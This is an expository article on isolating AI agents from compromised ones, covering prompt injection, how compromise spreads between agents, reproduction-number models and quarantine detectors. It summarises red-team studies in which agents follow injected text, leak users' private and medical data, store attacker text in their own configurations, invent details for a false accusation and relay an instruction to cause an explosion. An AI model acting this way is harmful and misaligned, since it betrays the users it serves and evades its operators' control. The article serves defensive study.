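# AI systems designed not to connect to compromised systems: how well isolation works and what it costs

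## What it means for one system to be unable to connect to another

In computer security, isolation is the absence or deliberate restriction of the paths by which one system can affect another. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, an early theoretical paper on programs that copy themselves into other programs, observed that military computer protection already depended largely on isolation. He concluded that it was the only policy anyone could then prove safe, but called it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from the work of others. Both judgements matter again now that AI systems read mail and web pages, exchange messages and act on what they read, because an attacker who takes over one may reach others through it. Designers can respond by building systems that cannot accept what a compromised system sends, or can accept it only in a restricted form.

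### Agents, links and compromise

An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it read sources, keep memory, use tools and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and a scaffold, which adds particular tools, memory and services. It defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a formatted request, a message in ordinary English or a file that both can write to. Shared services and training data should also count as links, because one system's output can change what another does through them.

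A compromised system is one that acts on instructions, or on altered state, that its operator did not authorise. The shallowest compromise is in the current input. An agent's prompt, the text the model works from, contains both the user's task and whatever the agent has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model may follow instructions in that material as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling its reader to forward the last ten messages to some address, and a model may do so even though a clerk would find the line odd and ignore it.

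A compromise can also extend beyond the agent's current input. The agent may save the attacker's text to its memory and read it again next week. Somebody may have tampered with a tool in the surrounding software. Or the fault may lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Discarding the input ends a compromise that is confined to it, but *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes poisoned memories that outlast the original conversation and poisoned fine-tuning data that corrupts the model itself, neither of which a restart fixes.

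Contagion occurs when one compromised system compromises another, which can then compromise others. In the simplest form, the injected text includes an instruction to repeat that text in the next message. The spread grows or dies out depending on the reproduction number, which is the average number of other systems that each compromised system compromises.

### Why no design shuts out exactly the compromised systems

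Suppose a waterworks runs one agent that reads outside mail and another that controls a pump. A contractor writes that she will service the pump on 14 May, so the mail agent asks the pump agent to stop the pump that morning, and it does. Now suppose an attacker sends mail containing a paragraph that causes the mail agent to request the same stop on the same day, when no contractor is coming and the town needs the water. The two requests may be identical, so the pump agent may not be able to tell from the text of a request whether it was produced by a compromise.

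The designer might then examine the sender, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it is a virus, meaning whether it infects other programs. Cohen (1984) proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* by supposing that such a procedure, D, exists. He then described a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D reports no virus, and infects nothing if D reports a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Cohen extended the argument to detection by behaviour.

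The result rules out only a detector that is right about every program. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, there is a detector that catches it. A detector can also catch many viruses if it is allowed to flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise treats the impossibility as a reason to aim for methods that work well in practice. Both were writing about ordinary programs. For language models, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove separately that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible where instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. This claim also concerns only perfect prevention, and the paper gives no rate at which attacks succeed.

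*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports on a system of six agents with standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Across 14 kinds of attack, four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one that took them outside their permitted role. The paper's explanation is that injected instructions and legitimate messages from other agents arrive through the same text channel, and agents cannot reliably tell them apart. Six agents in one system is a small sample, but the explanation would apply to any agents that communicate in free text.

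The designer must therefore either block a whole class of systems or messages, including healthy ones, or judge each counterpart and accept that some judgements will be wrong. Blocking the class could mean that no outside mail may influence the pump, whoever wrote it. Reid and colleagues are pessimistic about judging counterparts on open networks. Evidence of good conduct builds up only over many interactions, and a hostile counterpart can create it by behaving well at first. The designer may not even know what kind of counterpart is there, since a service built for human customers may be dealing with a customer's agent. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterpart may be hostile, which is close to blocking the whole class.

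Cohen thought that cautious judging would leave less and less data that anyone may use. Tracing exactly which data has influenced which is computationally intractable, so practical systems make cautious estimates. One rule for doing this gives every output the lowest trust level of any of its inputs, so a single doubtful input lowers the trust level of everything that later draws on it. The loss of usable data isn't quite inevitable, because people can re-examine material and restore its trust level, and Cohen suggested testing and verification for this purpose. But that takes work and requires judging the material again.

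### Inability and refusal

The pump agent could be safe from the mail agent through either inability or refusal, which fail in different ways. Inability means that no path runs between them, so nothing can arrive, whatever anyone writes. Refusal means that a path exists, but a rule blocks its use or the model itself declines to use it.

A model's refusal fails when an attacker finds the right wording. Training a model on examples of injection helps, according to *Twin Agent* (2026), but models trained this way remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are tuned against a particular defence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. A defence that stops most attacks on a fixed list may therefore still fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

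A rule enforced outside the model is harder to defeat by persuading the model. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a fixed table of the tools each role may use stopped every attempt in the test suite to gain extra powers, because even a fully compromised agent could not call a tool its role lacked. That agent is effectively unable to exceed its role, but the limit is still a software rule that an administrator can misconfigure and that covers only what its author anticipated. In the same paper, receiving agents also checked a cryptographic signature on each message and held back unsigned ones, and the success rate of indirect injection fell from 43% to 9.5%. But a signature only establishes who sent a message, so a compromised agent that still holds its own key can sign whatever it sends.

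If a system is unable to connect to another, no wording an attacker finds can make it connect. This protection fails if there is a residual link, a path that remains after somebody has declared the system isolated. Cohen gave the example of military compartments, which contain an infection only as long as nobody has access to two of them at once. In the systems of his day, people did have such access. A path can also appear later. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted and answered messages from a bot that the researchers controlled. Inspecting the agent on the day it was installed would not have revealed this link.

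Another weakness of inability is that it blocks useful messages along with harmful ones. If the pump agent can receive nothing from outside, it can't receive a genuine warning about a burst main.

### Four designs for the waterworks

The simplest design removes the link. The two agents share no channel, and an operator who learns of the service visit enters the date at the pump's own console. An injected instruction can still do damage in the mail agent, but it cannot reach the pump unless a person relays it. For example, an operator might copy a false date from a summary written by the compromised agent. Cohen left this route, which he called the covert channel through the user, out of his analysis. Entering dates by hand also takes staff time and delays every honest contractor.

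A second design makes the link one-way. The pump agent sends pressure readings to the mail agent, which uses them to answer customers, and nothing travels back. Industrial plants enforce this with data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Neither the attacker nor the contractor can then stop the pump by mail. The link also has to block the direction in which the harm would travel. In 1984 Cohen built a demonstration virus on a computer that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, which protect secrets by letting information flow only towards higher security levels. The virus moved from a lower level to a higher one without exploiting any flaw, because the rules allowed information to flow that way. At the waterworks, the mail agent is likewise still exposed to anything a compromised pump agent sends.

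The link can also stay open in both directions but carry less. Suppose the mail agent may send the pump agent only a date and one choice from a list, "stop for service" or "no change", with no free text. An instruction to run the pump dry does not fit into a date field. The limit on length may also help, since successful attacks on the strongest recent models seem to need fairly long injected passages, according to *Twin Agent*. An attacker can still send a false value of the permitted kind and have the pump stopped on the wrong day, but he cannot change its speed. The restriction also makes the system less flexible. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that designs such as CaMeL, which keeps the model that reads untrusted material away from the choice of tools, cannot express a task whose steps must depend on that material. For example, the mail agent has no field for passing on a contractor's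 message that the pump need only stop if its bearing runs hot.

The last design, known as quarantine, keeps the full link and cuts it when a compromise is suspected. Until then, the waterworks keeps all the benefits of the link. But its protection depends on accurate detection, because a missed compromise reaches the pump and a false alarm costs a service visit. Detection must also be fast. In each of Cohen's five experiments on a shared Unix computer, the attacker gained all system rights in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. A human watching agents that exchange messages at machine speed may have even less time. Cleanup is still needed after the link is cut, and a cleaned program can be reinfected if the system is still running. Cohen suggested isolating a group of users and cleaning up there while the others carried on working.

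### Links that are not cables

The two agents can be connected by more than the messages they exchange. The survey by Jing and colleagues lists five boundaries at which an agent system can lose isolation, and the waterworks has all of them.

| Boundary | What good isolation means | How it could fail at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's text remains a request or data, below the developer's instructions in authority | An employee's question overrides the mail agent's standing rules |
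| Agent and tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | The description of a calendar tool contains an instruction, and the model follows it |
| Agent and execution | Something can check, delay or block a decision before it takes effect | The pump agent's output goes straight to the motor |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message is a bounded contribution that others can verify | The pump agent carries out any request from the mail agent |
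| System and environment | Mail, web pages and stored memories remain observations | A paragraph in a supplier's mail becomes a command |

Of the five boundaries Jing and colleagues describe, only the agent-to-agent boundary resembles a connection between two machines. They give each interface *i* a contract Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which lists the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. A transfer violates isolation only when it effectively carries more than the contract allows, so crossing an interface is not in itself unsafe. When a chain of transfers leads to harm, they call the earliest interface violated the primary boundary and count later violations as propagation.

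In the waterworks example, the violation occurs at the boundary between system and environment, when the mail agent treats a paragraph of the attacker's mail as an instruction. The mail's arrival is not a violation, and the request to the pump agent and the stopped motor are propagation. Cutting the channel between the agents therefore protects the pump from requests sent over that channel, but the mail agent can still treat mail as instructions. If both agents read the same calendar, a false entry there can also stop the pump. The definition is less useful for deciding individual cases, because someone still has to judge how much authority a passage of free text carries in practice, and that judgement was unreliable in the first place.

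Two agents can be linked even if they never exchange anything. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents at dozens of unconnected organisations use the same community-run tool server. An attacker alters one tool so that its answers carry instructions, and the compromise reaches all the agents. The mail agent and the pump agent could be linked in the same way through a shared tool, memory store or model. To establish that nothing from the mail agent can reach the pump, an engineer would have to check each of these as well as the network.

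## How a compromise spreads between AI agents, and which cuts stop it

The waterworks has only two agents, and its designers need to know whether an attack on one can reach the other. On a network of hundreds of agents, an attack will probably succeed against one of them eventually, and the designers also need to know how many others it will spread to. That depends on how often a compromise crosses each link and on whether the links lead back to the agent where it started. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early paper that showed injected text copying itself from agent to agent.

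### A test on a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on an internal company platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. They had persistent memory, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send each other direct messages, trade goods and make payments. By the time of the test, they had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on one another's votes. The platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use tools, and blocked those with low reputation scores from some tools.

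In the first attack, the researchers sent one message to one agent in a test group of six. That agent disclosed its user's private data, chose another agent and forwarded the message, and the next agent did the same. The message reached all six agents, then returned to the first and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then the attack had used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the victims' users. The attack worked because the agents did what another agent asked, so it needed no software flaw.

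The result is six successes out of six, not out of more than 100. If the true success rate were only 61%, six successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Each agent forwarded the message to one other agent at a time, so the chain grew by one agent per step, and the test can't show how fast a compromise would spread through the whole platform.

The other three failures also depended on agents interacting. In one, the attacker got an agent to post a false accusation against another agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. In another failure, agents that tried to verify a request got their confirmation from accounts the attacker also controlled. One of these agents then disclosed whom it had been messaging and about what. A second agent added the attacker's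 text to its own standing instructions, which is worse because the text stays there after the conversation ends.

The last failure was a leak through an intermediary. An agent reworded the attacker's request and passed it to the target agent, which could not tell where the request came from. The target gave the intermediary a user's medical schedule and other personal details, and the intermediary relayed them to the attacker. A signature check would not have caught this because the intermediary was a genuine agent, and a filter that looks for copies of a known text would have missed the reworded request.

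A few agents also began posting warnings about suspicious content without being told to. One wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research doesn't say how far the attacks' success rate fell. The warnings spread through the same forum as the false accusation, so closing the forum to stop the accusation would also have stopped the warnings.

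Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many hops a message can make, quarantining suspected outbreaks and recording what each agent tells the others. It reports no trial of these defences. The closest thing to a trial was the limit on actions, which stopped the circulating message only after all six agents had disclosed data.

### The reproduction number

If the reproduction number R is 0.5, one compromised agent leads on average to half an agent in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on, for a total of two agents including the first. For any R below one, the average total is 1/(1 − R), which is ten agents when R is 0.9 and a hundred when R is 0.99. The spread therefore ends when R is below one, but it may compromise many agents first. With R at 1.5, the tenth generation alone contains about 58 agents on average, if the network is large enough. Even then, a particular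 outbreak can die out early by chance.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats the number as the product of five factors, which gives a designer several ways to lower it. The values in the table are invented, and their product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75.

| Factor | Example | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per day with other agents | 10 | Removing message links |
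| Days for which the compromised agent stays active | 0.5 | Faster detection, and withdrawal of the agent's credentials |
| Chance that a message arrives | 0.8 | Quarantine of the sender |
| Chance that it succeeds on arrival | 0.25 | Strict parsing, and formats that cannot carry instructions |
| Chance that the compromise lasts | 0.75 | Startup files that the agent cannot change |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the result, and setting one to zero stops the spread along that link. The last factor has some experimental support. Matsuoka summarises *AgentWorm* (2026), a laboratory study of OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. A single message led agents to store the attacker's text in their startup configuration and pass it to others, and the whole chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a temporary sandbox made them unable to write to that configuration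 and reduced the success rate to zero. The most effective written warning in the agents' instructions, which relied on them to refuse, only reduced it from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configurations that could be read had the sandbox switched on.

The same study found that filtering out the harmful command stopped the immediate damage, but the attack text stayed in the configuration and continued to spread. The agent then shows no symptoms, so its operator may believe the attack has failed. If the agent later passes the text to one with wider permissions, the harmful command may run there.

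### Two classes of agents that compromise each other

A single average for a whole fleet can hide a loop through which a compromise keeps spreading. Matsuoka considers a fleet with two classes of agents. Networked agents (class N) can write messages and shared files. More isolated agents (class S) use tools but still read some of what class N produces. B(i,j) is the average number of class-j agents that one compromised class-i agent compromises before somebody removes it.

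| Source of the compromise | New N agents | New S agents |
|---|---|---|
| One N agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One S agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All the values are synthetic. Matsuoka chose them to show how the method works, and nobody has measured them in a real fleet.

Spread between the classes can sustain an outbreak even though the values within each class, 0.75 for N and 0.45 for S, are both below one. An N agent also compromises 0.40 S agents, and each of those compromises 0.55 N agents, which adds 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 N agents two generations later.

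The largest eigenvalue of the matrix accounts for all the routes together. It is the factor by which the number of new compromises grows from one generation to the next, once the mix of N and S has settled. For a two-by-two matrix, it is the larger solution of λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0, where a and d are the within-class values and b and c are the cross-class values. Here the equation is λ² − 1.20λ + 0.1175 = 0, so λ = (1.20 + √0.97)/2 = 1.092. New compromises therefore grow by about 9% per generation and double roughly every eight generations, so the spread sustains itself even though both within-class values are below one.

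A simpler test shows whether the loop between the classes pushes a fleet over the threshold. If a and d are both below one, the largest eigenvalue exceeds one exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the greatest strength it can have without pushing the fleet over the threshold. In the example, the loop's strength is 0.22 and the limit is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the fleet is over the threshold.

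Matsuoka compares this baseline with a controlled case in which the rows are (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12), and the largest eigenvalue is 0.381. He attributes the change to a package of controls that includes isolating messages, holding back imported material and removing compromised agents faster. Because all four values are invented and fall together, the comparison does not show which control matters most.

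Making one cut at a time is more instructive. The calculations below use the baseline values but are not Matsuoka's. If a designer removes either cross-class term and leaves the other three values unchanged, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.75. The two cuts are equally good by that measure, but they protect different agents. The table gives the average total number of compromised agents, including the first.

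| Link removed | Outbreak starts with one N agent | Outbreak starts with one S agent |
|---|---|---|
| S to N | 4 N and 2.9 S | 1.8 S and no N |
| N to S | 4 N and no S | 1.8 S and 4 N |

If each compromised N agent compromises 0.75 other N agents on average, a compromise that starts with one N agent reaches 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 N agents, including the first. If N can still reach S, each of these four directly compromises an average of 0.40 S agents, for a total of 1.6. Each of those S agents leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.8 compromised S agents, including itself, which brings the total in S to about 2.9. If nothing can pass from N to S, a compromise that begins in N can't reach the S agents.

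At the waterworks, the mail agent belongs to N and the pump agent to S. An operator who expects attacks to arrive by mail should remove the link from N to S, which a one-way connection can do in hardware. Removing the link from S to N would give the same eigenvalue but leave the pump exposed. If the attacker is more likely to come in through a tool that only the S agents use, the operator should instead remove the link from S to N, because removing the N-to-S link would still leave four N agents compromised on average.

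A partial cut can also mislead by meeting the threshold while still allowing a large spread. If the designer only reduces the S-to-N value from 0.55 to 0.30, the largest eigenvalue is 0.977, just below the threshold of one. But one compromised N agent still leads on average to 31 compromised N agents and 23 compromised S agents before the spread dies out. A designer should therefore check the expected total as well as the threshold, particularly where each compromised agent can do serious harm.

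### Links that carry exploits and links that carry requests

The two-class model divides the agents into groups, while *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) divides the links. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, are concerned that banks may come to rely on large fleets of agents built on the same model.

The first kind of link is technical: a shared password, a shared tool or a service that one agent can reach on another. An attacker who exploits it compromises the receiving agent. Each agent has c such links on average, and a compromise crosses each with probability q. The second kind is a message link, through which a compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised and a healthy agent carries it out using its own legitimate permissions. Each agent has c′ of these links, and a request succeeds with probability p. The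 reproduction number, which Nagaraj and Lee call the branching ratio, is cq + c′p.

Suppose, again with invented values, that each agent has four technical links that each transmit a compromise with probability 0.2 and five message links that each transmit it with probability 0.1. The technical layer contributes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the message layer 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A network team auditing only the technical layer and an AI team auditing only the message layer would each find a value below one, but the sum is 1.3, so the compromise keeps spreading.

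Nagaraj and Lee also give a formula for the size of an outbreak that takes hold in a large fleet. It reaches a fraction S of the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS) and β is the branching ratio. For β = 1.3, this is about 42%. In their simulation of 4,000 agents, they kept the technical layer at 0.8 and strengthened the message layer. Large outbreaks appeared once the message layer passed 0.2. They reached 31% of the fleet at 0.4 and 64% at 0.8.

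The sum depends on Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that an agent that has only accepted a request spreads the compromise by both routes. Such an agent might instead pass on only the request, because it has no exploit to transmit. In that case, the larger of the two terms is compared with the threshold instead of their sum, and with 0.8 and 0.5 the spread would die out even if nothing is closed. The table shows both cases for an outbreak that begins with one technically compromised agent. The first figure in each cell is the one to compare with the threshold, and the totals include the first agent.

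| Layers left open | A persuaded agent spreads by both routes | A persuaded agent spreads only by messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.3, spread sustains itself | 0.8, ends after 10 agents on average |
| Technical only | 0.8, ends after 5 | 0.8, ends after 5 |
| Messages only | 0.5, ends after 2 | 0.5, ends after 2 |

Closing either layer is enough here, but closing the technical layer has more effect because it is larger. Which column applies depends on what the persuaded agent does. Nagaraj and Lee think a persuaded agent in a shared workspace will usually spread the compromise by both routes, since the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. That seems plausible for agents that share a code repository, but less plausible for an agent that can only approve payments. The sum is the safer choice for an audit because using it raises the alarm earlier.

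If each compromised agent infects more than one other on average through messages alone, closing technical links cannot stop the spread. With ten message links per agent and a 0.12 probability of infection through each, that average is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches at least 31% of the fleet even if no technical link remains. In the Microsoft test, the message similarly spread among six agents without any exploit.

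Segmentation, the usual way to contain an outbreak on a computer network, works less well when agents can send messages between blocks. In a fleet with a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches 80% of the agents. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that dividing the fleet into four isolated blocks limits it to 20%, and sixteen blocks limit it to 5%. These limits hold only if messages also stop at the block boundaries and the attack begins in one place. If agents in different blocks can still write to one another and the branching ratio of the message layer exceeds one, the minimum reach of an outbreak is the same however many blocks there are. An attacker who starts in every block still reaches 80% of the agents.

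The two layers need different controls. Firewalls and separate passwords reduce c and q. Reducing p requires agents that can tell their own user's instructions from text that another agent supplied, and whose permissions do not extend to requests from other agents. Restricting which agents may write to which others reduces c′. Using different models in different agents may help less than it seems, because a convincing request may work on many models, even though an exploit written for one program often fails on another.

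Nobody has good estimates of p. As evidence, Nagaraj and Lee offer an experiment in which language models made trading decisions. Reversing the colours that marked good and bad news, without changing the stated probabilities, made about a quarter of the decisions wrong. This shows that presentation can determine what a model does, but not how often one agent persuades another.

### What the models leave out

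Both models assume that each transmission succeeds or fails independently of the others, which may not be true of agents that run on the same AI model. If each recipient on the five message links decides separately, with a success probability of 0.1, a compromised agent persuades half an agent on average and the spread dies out. But suppose that one text in ten persuades every agent in the fleet and the other nine persuade none. The average is still 0.5, but the text that works has a reproduction number of 5, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for it. The independence assumption may therefore be the most serious weakness of the calculation for agents that share a model.

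The success rates also change over time. On the Microsoft platform, some attacks succeeded less often as warnings circulated. Rates can also rise as attackers settle on requests that work. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents may defer to one another more when they are short of time or evidence, though no experiment has yet tested this. The links can change too. In the Zenity Labs demonstration, an injected instruction created a new one. A reproduction number measured last month may therefore not be accurate for the fleet today.

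Both thresholds describe only the early phase, when almost every agent that a compromise reaches is still healthy, so they don't predict the final damage. As healthy agents run out, new compromises slow down and then stop. That happened within minutes in the Microsoft test group, although the message kept circulating and consuming the victims' budgets. A small fleet can also take serious damage when the reproduction number is below one, because an average of five compromised agents is tolerable in a fleet of 10,000 but is most of a fleet of eight.

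The formula for the two-layer model also assumes that links are scattered at random, so most agents have a similar number. Many real networks have hubs, such as an agent that assigns work to all the others. Suppose agents still average four technical links, but one in twenty has 42 and the rest have two. A compromise that follows a random link reaches a hub slightly more than half the time, and can then spread along 41 other links. The average number of onward links is then 22 rather than 4. With a transmission probability of 0.2, the technical layer contributes 4.4 instead of 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network. An operator with a limited budget should probably restrict the hubs first.

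The reproduction number's largest omission is compromise through a common supplier. If a poisoned tool or a faulty model update reaches hundreds of agents at once, the reproduction number does not count them, because they haven't compromised one another. Matsuoka treats such a release as an outside event, separate from his matrix, but its effects can combine with the spread between agents. In a fleet of 1,000 with a reproduction number of 0.5, one compromised agent leads to two compromised agents in total. If a supplier compromises 200 agents on the same day, the total is about 320, according to a formula that Nagaraj and Lee use for outbreaks with many starting points.

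Adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a shared failure. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents and measured the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases. When all failures were independent, that loss approached the average across all cases as the fleet grew. When there was also a 3% chance of a shared failure, it stayed at about 0.75, on a scale where the shared failure causes each agent a loss of 1, although the average across all cases was 0.18. Cutting the links between agents would not change the 0.75 figure either, because the harm does not travel over them.

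Matsuoka examines which combinations of cuts would stop one severe attack, a hidden instruction that makes many agents destroy data. He describes three routes by which it could reach a whole fleet. A supplier's release might already contain the instruction, which a later broadcast then activates. An attacker might plant it in shared memory after the release and activate it the same way. Or the agents might pass it to one another. Blocking messages between agents closes only the last route. To close all three, a defender must also either block the broadcasts or both check every release and control every write to lasting memory.

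The alternative is to cut something that every route needs, such as the permission to delete backups. This prevents the damage but doesn't stop the spread. The agents still have the instruction, and one may later receive the permission or pass the instruction to an agent with that permission.

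## Cutting off agents that look infected

To quarantine agents that look compromised, monitoring software represents the fleet as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each channel that carries messages from one agent to another. It scores each agent for signs of compromise, usually based on what the agent has written, then either cuts the channels of high-scoring agents or repairs the messages they send. The other agents continue the task, and the software scores every agent again after the next round of messages.

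### Attackers and the agents they persuade

Most earlier systems of this kind sort agents into two groups, healthy and attacking. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, infected. An attacking agent is one whose prompt, memory or tools the attacker has tampered with directly. An infected agent gave a sound reply at first, then switched to the attacker's answer after reading messages from other agents, though nobody had tampered with it.

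If attacking agent A infects agent B through its messages, cutting off only A leaves B infected and still able to write to C and D. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting attackers work for one round and then applying different defences. By the third round, the attack's success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for poisoned tools when the defence dealt with only the attackers than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

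Infected agents also help locate the attacker. If a compromise travels only through messages, every infected agent must have at least one compromised neighbour, so a defender can trace the infection from neighbour to neighbour back to its source. Zhou and colleagues' system, INFA-GUARD, relies on this.

It first converts each agent's replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each agent, it uses the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average so far. The change matters because an infected agent is one whose answers have changed. A graph neural network then combines each agent's data with its neighbours' data to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

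During training, a penalty discourages the network from giving an agent a high infection score when none of its neighbours looks compromised. The penalty is P(1 − a)²(1 − b)², where P is the agent's infection score and a and b are the highest attack and infection scores among its neighbours. For an agent with P = 0.8 and a and b both at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour's attack score rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to about 0.006.

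The software applies the same reasoning while the agents are working. It clears a suspect with no flagged neighbour if the suspect is more than two steps from any known attacker and has a steady infection score. If the suspect fails either test, the software flags its most suspicious neighbour as well. These rules make sense only if the graph contains all the links. A poisoned tool or a shared calendar can compromise an agent whose neighbours are all healthy, and the software might then clear it.

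INFA-GUARD treats attackers and infected agents differently. It replaces an attacker with a copy of the healthy agent that has the lowest attack score, including that agent's role, memory and tools. An infected agent stays in place, but a language model rewrites its replies to remove the malicious content. Both methods keep every position in the network filled, so the team can continue. Replacement suits the experiments, where all the agents answer the same question, but it would not suit the waterworks, where a copy of the mail agent could not run the pump.

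### How well INFA-GUARD contains an attack

Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on randomly connected teams of agents: misleading text in some agents' prompts (tested with three sets of questions), poisoned tools, and poisoned memories. The table gives results after three rounds for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The first figure in each cell is the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly. The second is the team's success rate, which is how often the majority answer was right or, for tool attacks, how often most agents resisted. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that also looks for anomalies in the graph but responds by cutting links.

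| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% / 41.7% | 31.7% / 68.3% | 23.3% / 76.7% |
| Prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% / 60.0% | 17.5% / 81.7% | 15.0% / 85.0% |
| Prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% / 81.7% | 6.7% / 93.3% | 6.7% / 93.3% |
| Poisoned tools | 67.5% / 33.3% | 13.1% / 88.7% | 2.1% / 98.3% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% / 63.3% | 18.0% / 83.3% | 6.1% / 96.7% |

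The advantage is largest for tools and memories, and there is none for mathematics. The remaining 6.7% in mathematics may be ordinary mistakes, since the measure counts any wrong answer and the rate was also 6.7% for undefended agents after one round. A defence called AgentSafe, which restricts what data agents can pass on, did better than INFA-GUARD against the tool attack when agents ran on the larger model Qwen3-235B, reducing it to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-GUARD. But AgentSafe left 75.8% of those agents wrong on the common-sense questions, compared with 13.4% for INFA-GUARD.

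Some of the gain over G-Safeguard may have little to do with finding compromised agents. GPT-4o rewrites the infected replies, and it is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and is instructed to give the correct answer. Replacing suspect agents' replies with a better model's answers would probably raise the team's score even if the detector were mediocre.

The detector also worked on larger teams without retraining. With 50 agents, the share affected after three rounds was 9.2%, compared with 17.3% without a defence. Models read only 7% more text and wrote only 9% more. But the detector needs training examples with the attackers and infected agents labelled. It also has to watch at least one round of messages before it can act, so INFA-GUARD can't stop an attack that does its harm with the first message.

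### What false alarms cost

Neither measure in the table directly counts healthy agents that the detector flags by mistake. In a large fleet, these can easily outnumber the compromised ones. As an invented example, suppose 10 agents in a fleet of 1,000 are compromised, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the healthy agents.

| | Cut off | Still connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 compromised agents | 9 | 1 |
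| 990 healthy agents | about 50 | about 940 |

Only about 15% of the agents that the fleet cuts off are compromised, even though the detector is right about 95% of the time. Healthy agents outnumber compromised ones 99 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

Whether cutting off suspected agents is worthwhile depends on what they can do. Isolation cuts off about 5.5 healthy agents for each compromised one, so it reduces harm on average only if a compromised agent left connected would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the loss of a healthy agent. That is likely for agents that can delete backups and unlikely for agents that summarise news, so an operator could reasonably set a lower threshold of suspicion for cutting off the first group. Rewriting a suspected agent's messages, as INFA-GUARD does, makes a false alarm less harmful because the healthy agent keeps working.

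The one remaining carrier can restart the outbreak if the reproduction number is still above one. Running the detector every day might catch it, but only if the detector's errors vary from day to day. A detector that missed the carrier because its messages look ordinary will probably miss it again the next day. False alarms also accumulate. If they are independent from day to day, the detector will have flagged about 40% of healthy agents at least once after ten days.

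A better detector would reduce both kinds of error, but it can't separate cases in which its evidence is identical. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) covers cases like the two identical requests at the waterworks, one genuine and one from an attacker. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must act on both requests with the same probability p. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. The same holds for a detector that receives identical messages from a healthy agent and a compromised one, unless it has other evidence that differs between them.

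### Making every agent more suspicious

An operator could also keep all the links and make the agents harder to persuade. This needs no detector, but suspicious agents may also refuse legitimate requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*.

Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager, a safety consultant and a technician that controlled a robot. Once normal work had begun, they sent one agent a message meant to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. They never sent it to the manager or the technician, so the instruction had to pass between agents to reach the robot. In one run, each agent put the instruction in its own words as it passed it on. The consultant described it to a modelling agent as an urgent job for a customer, the modelling agent told the manager, and the manager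 told the technician to prepare the robot.

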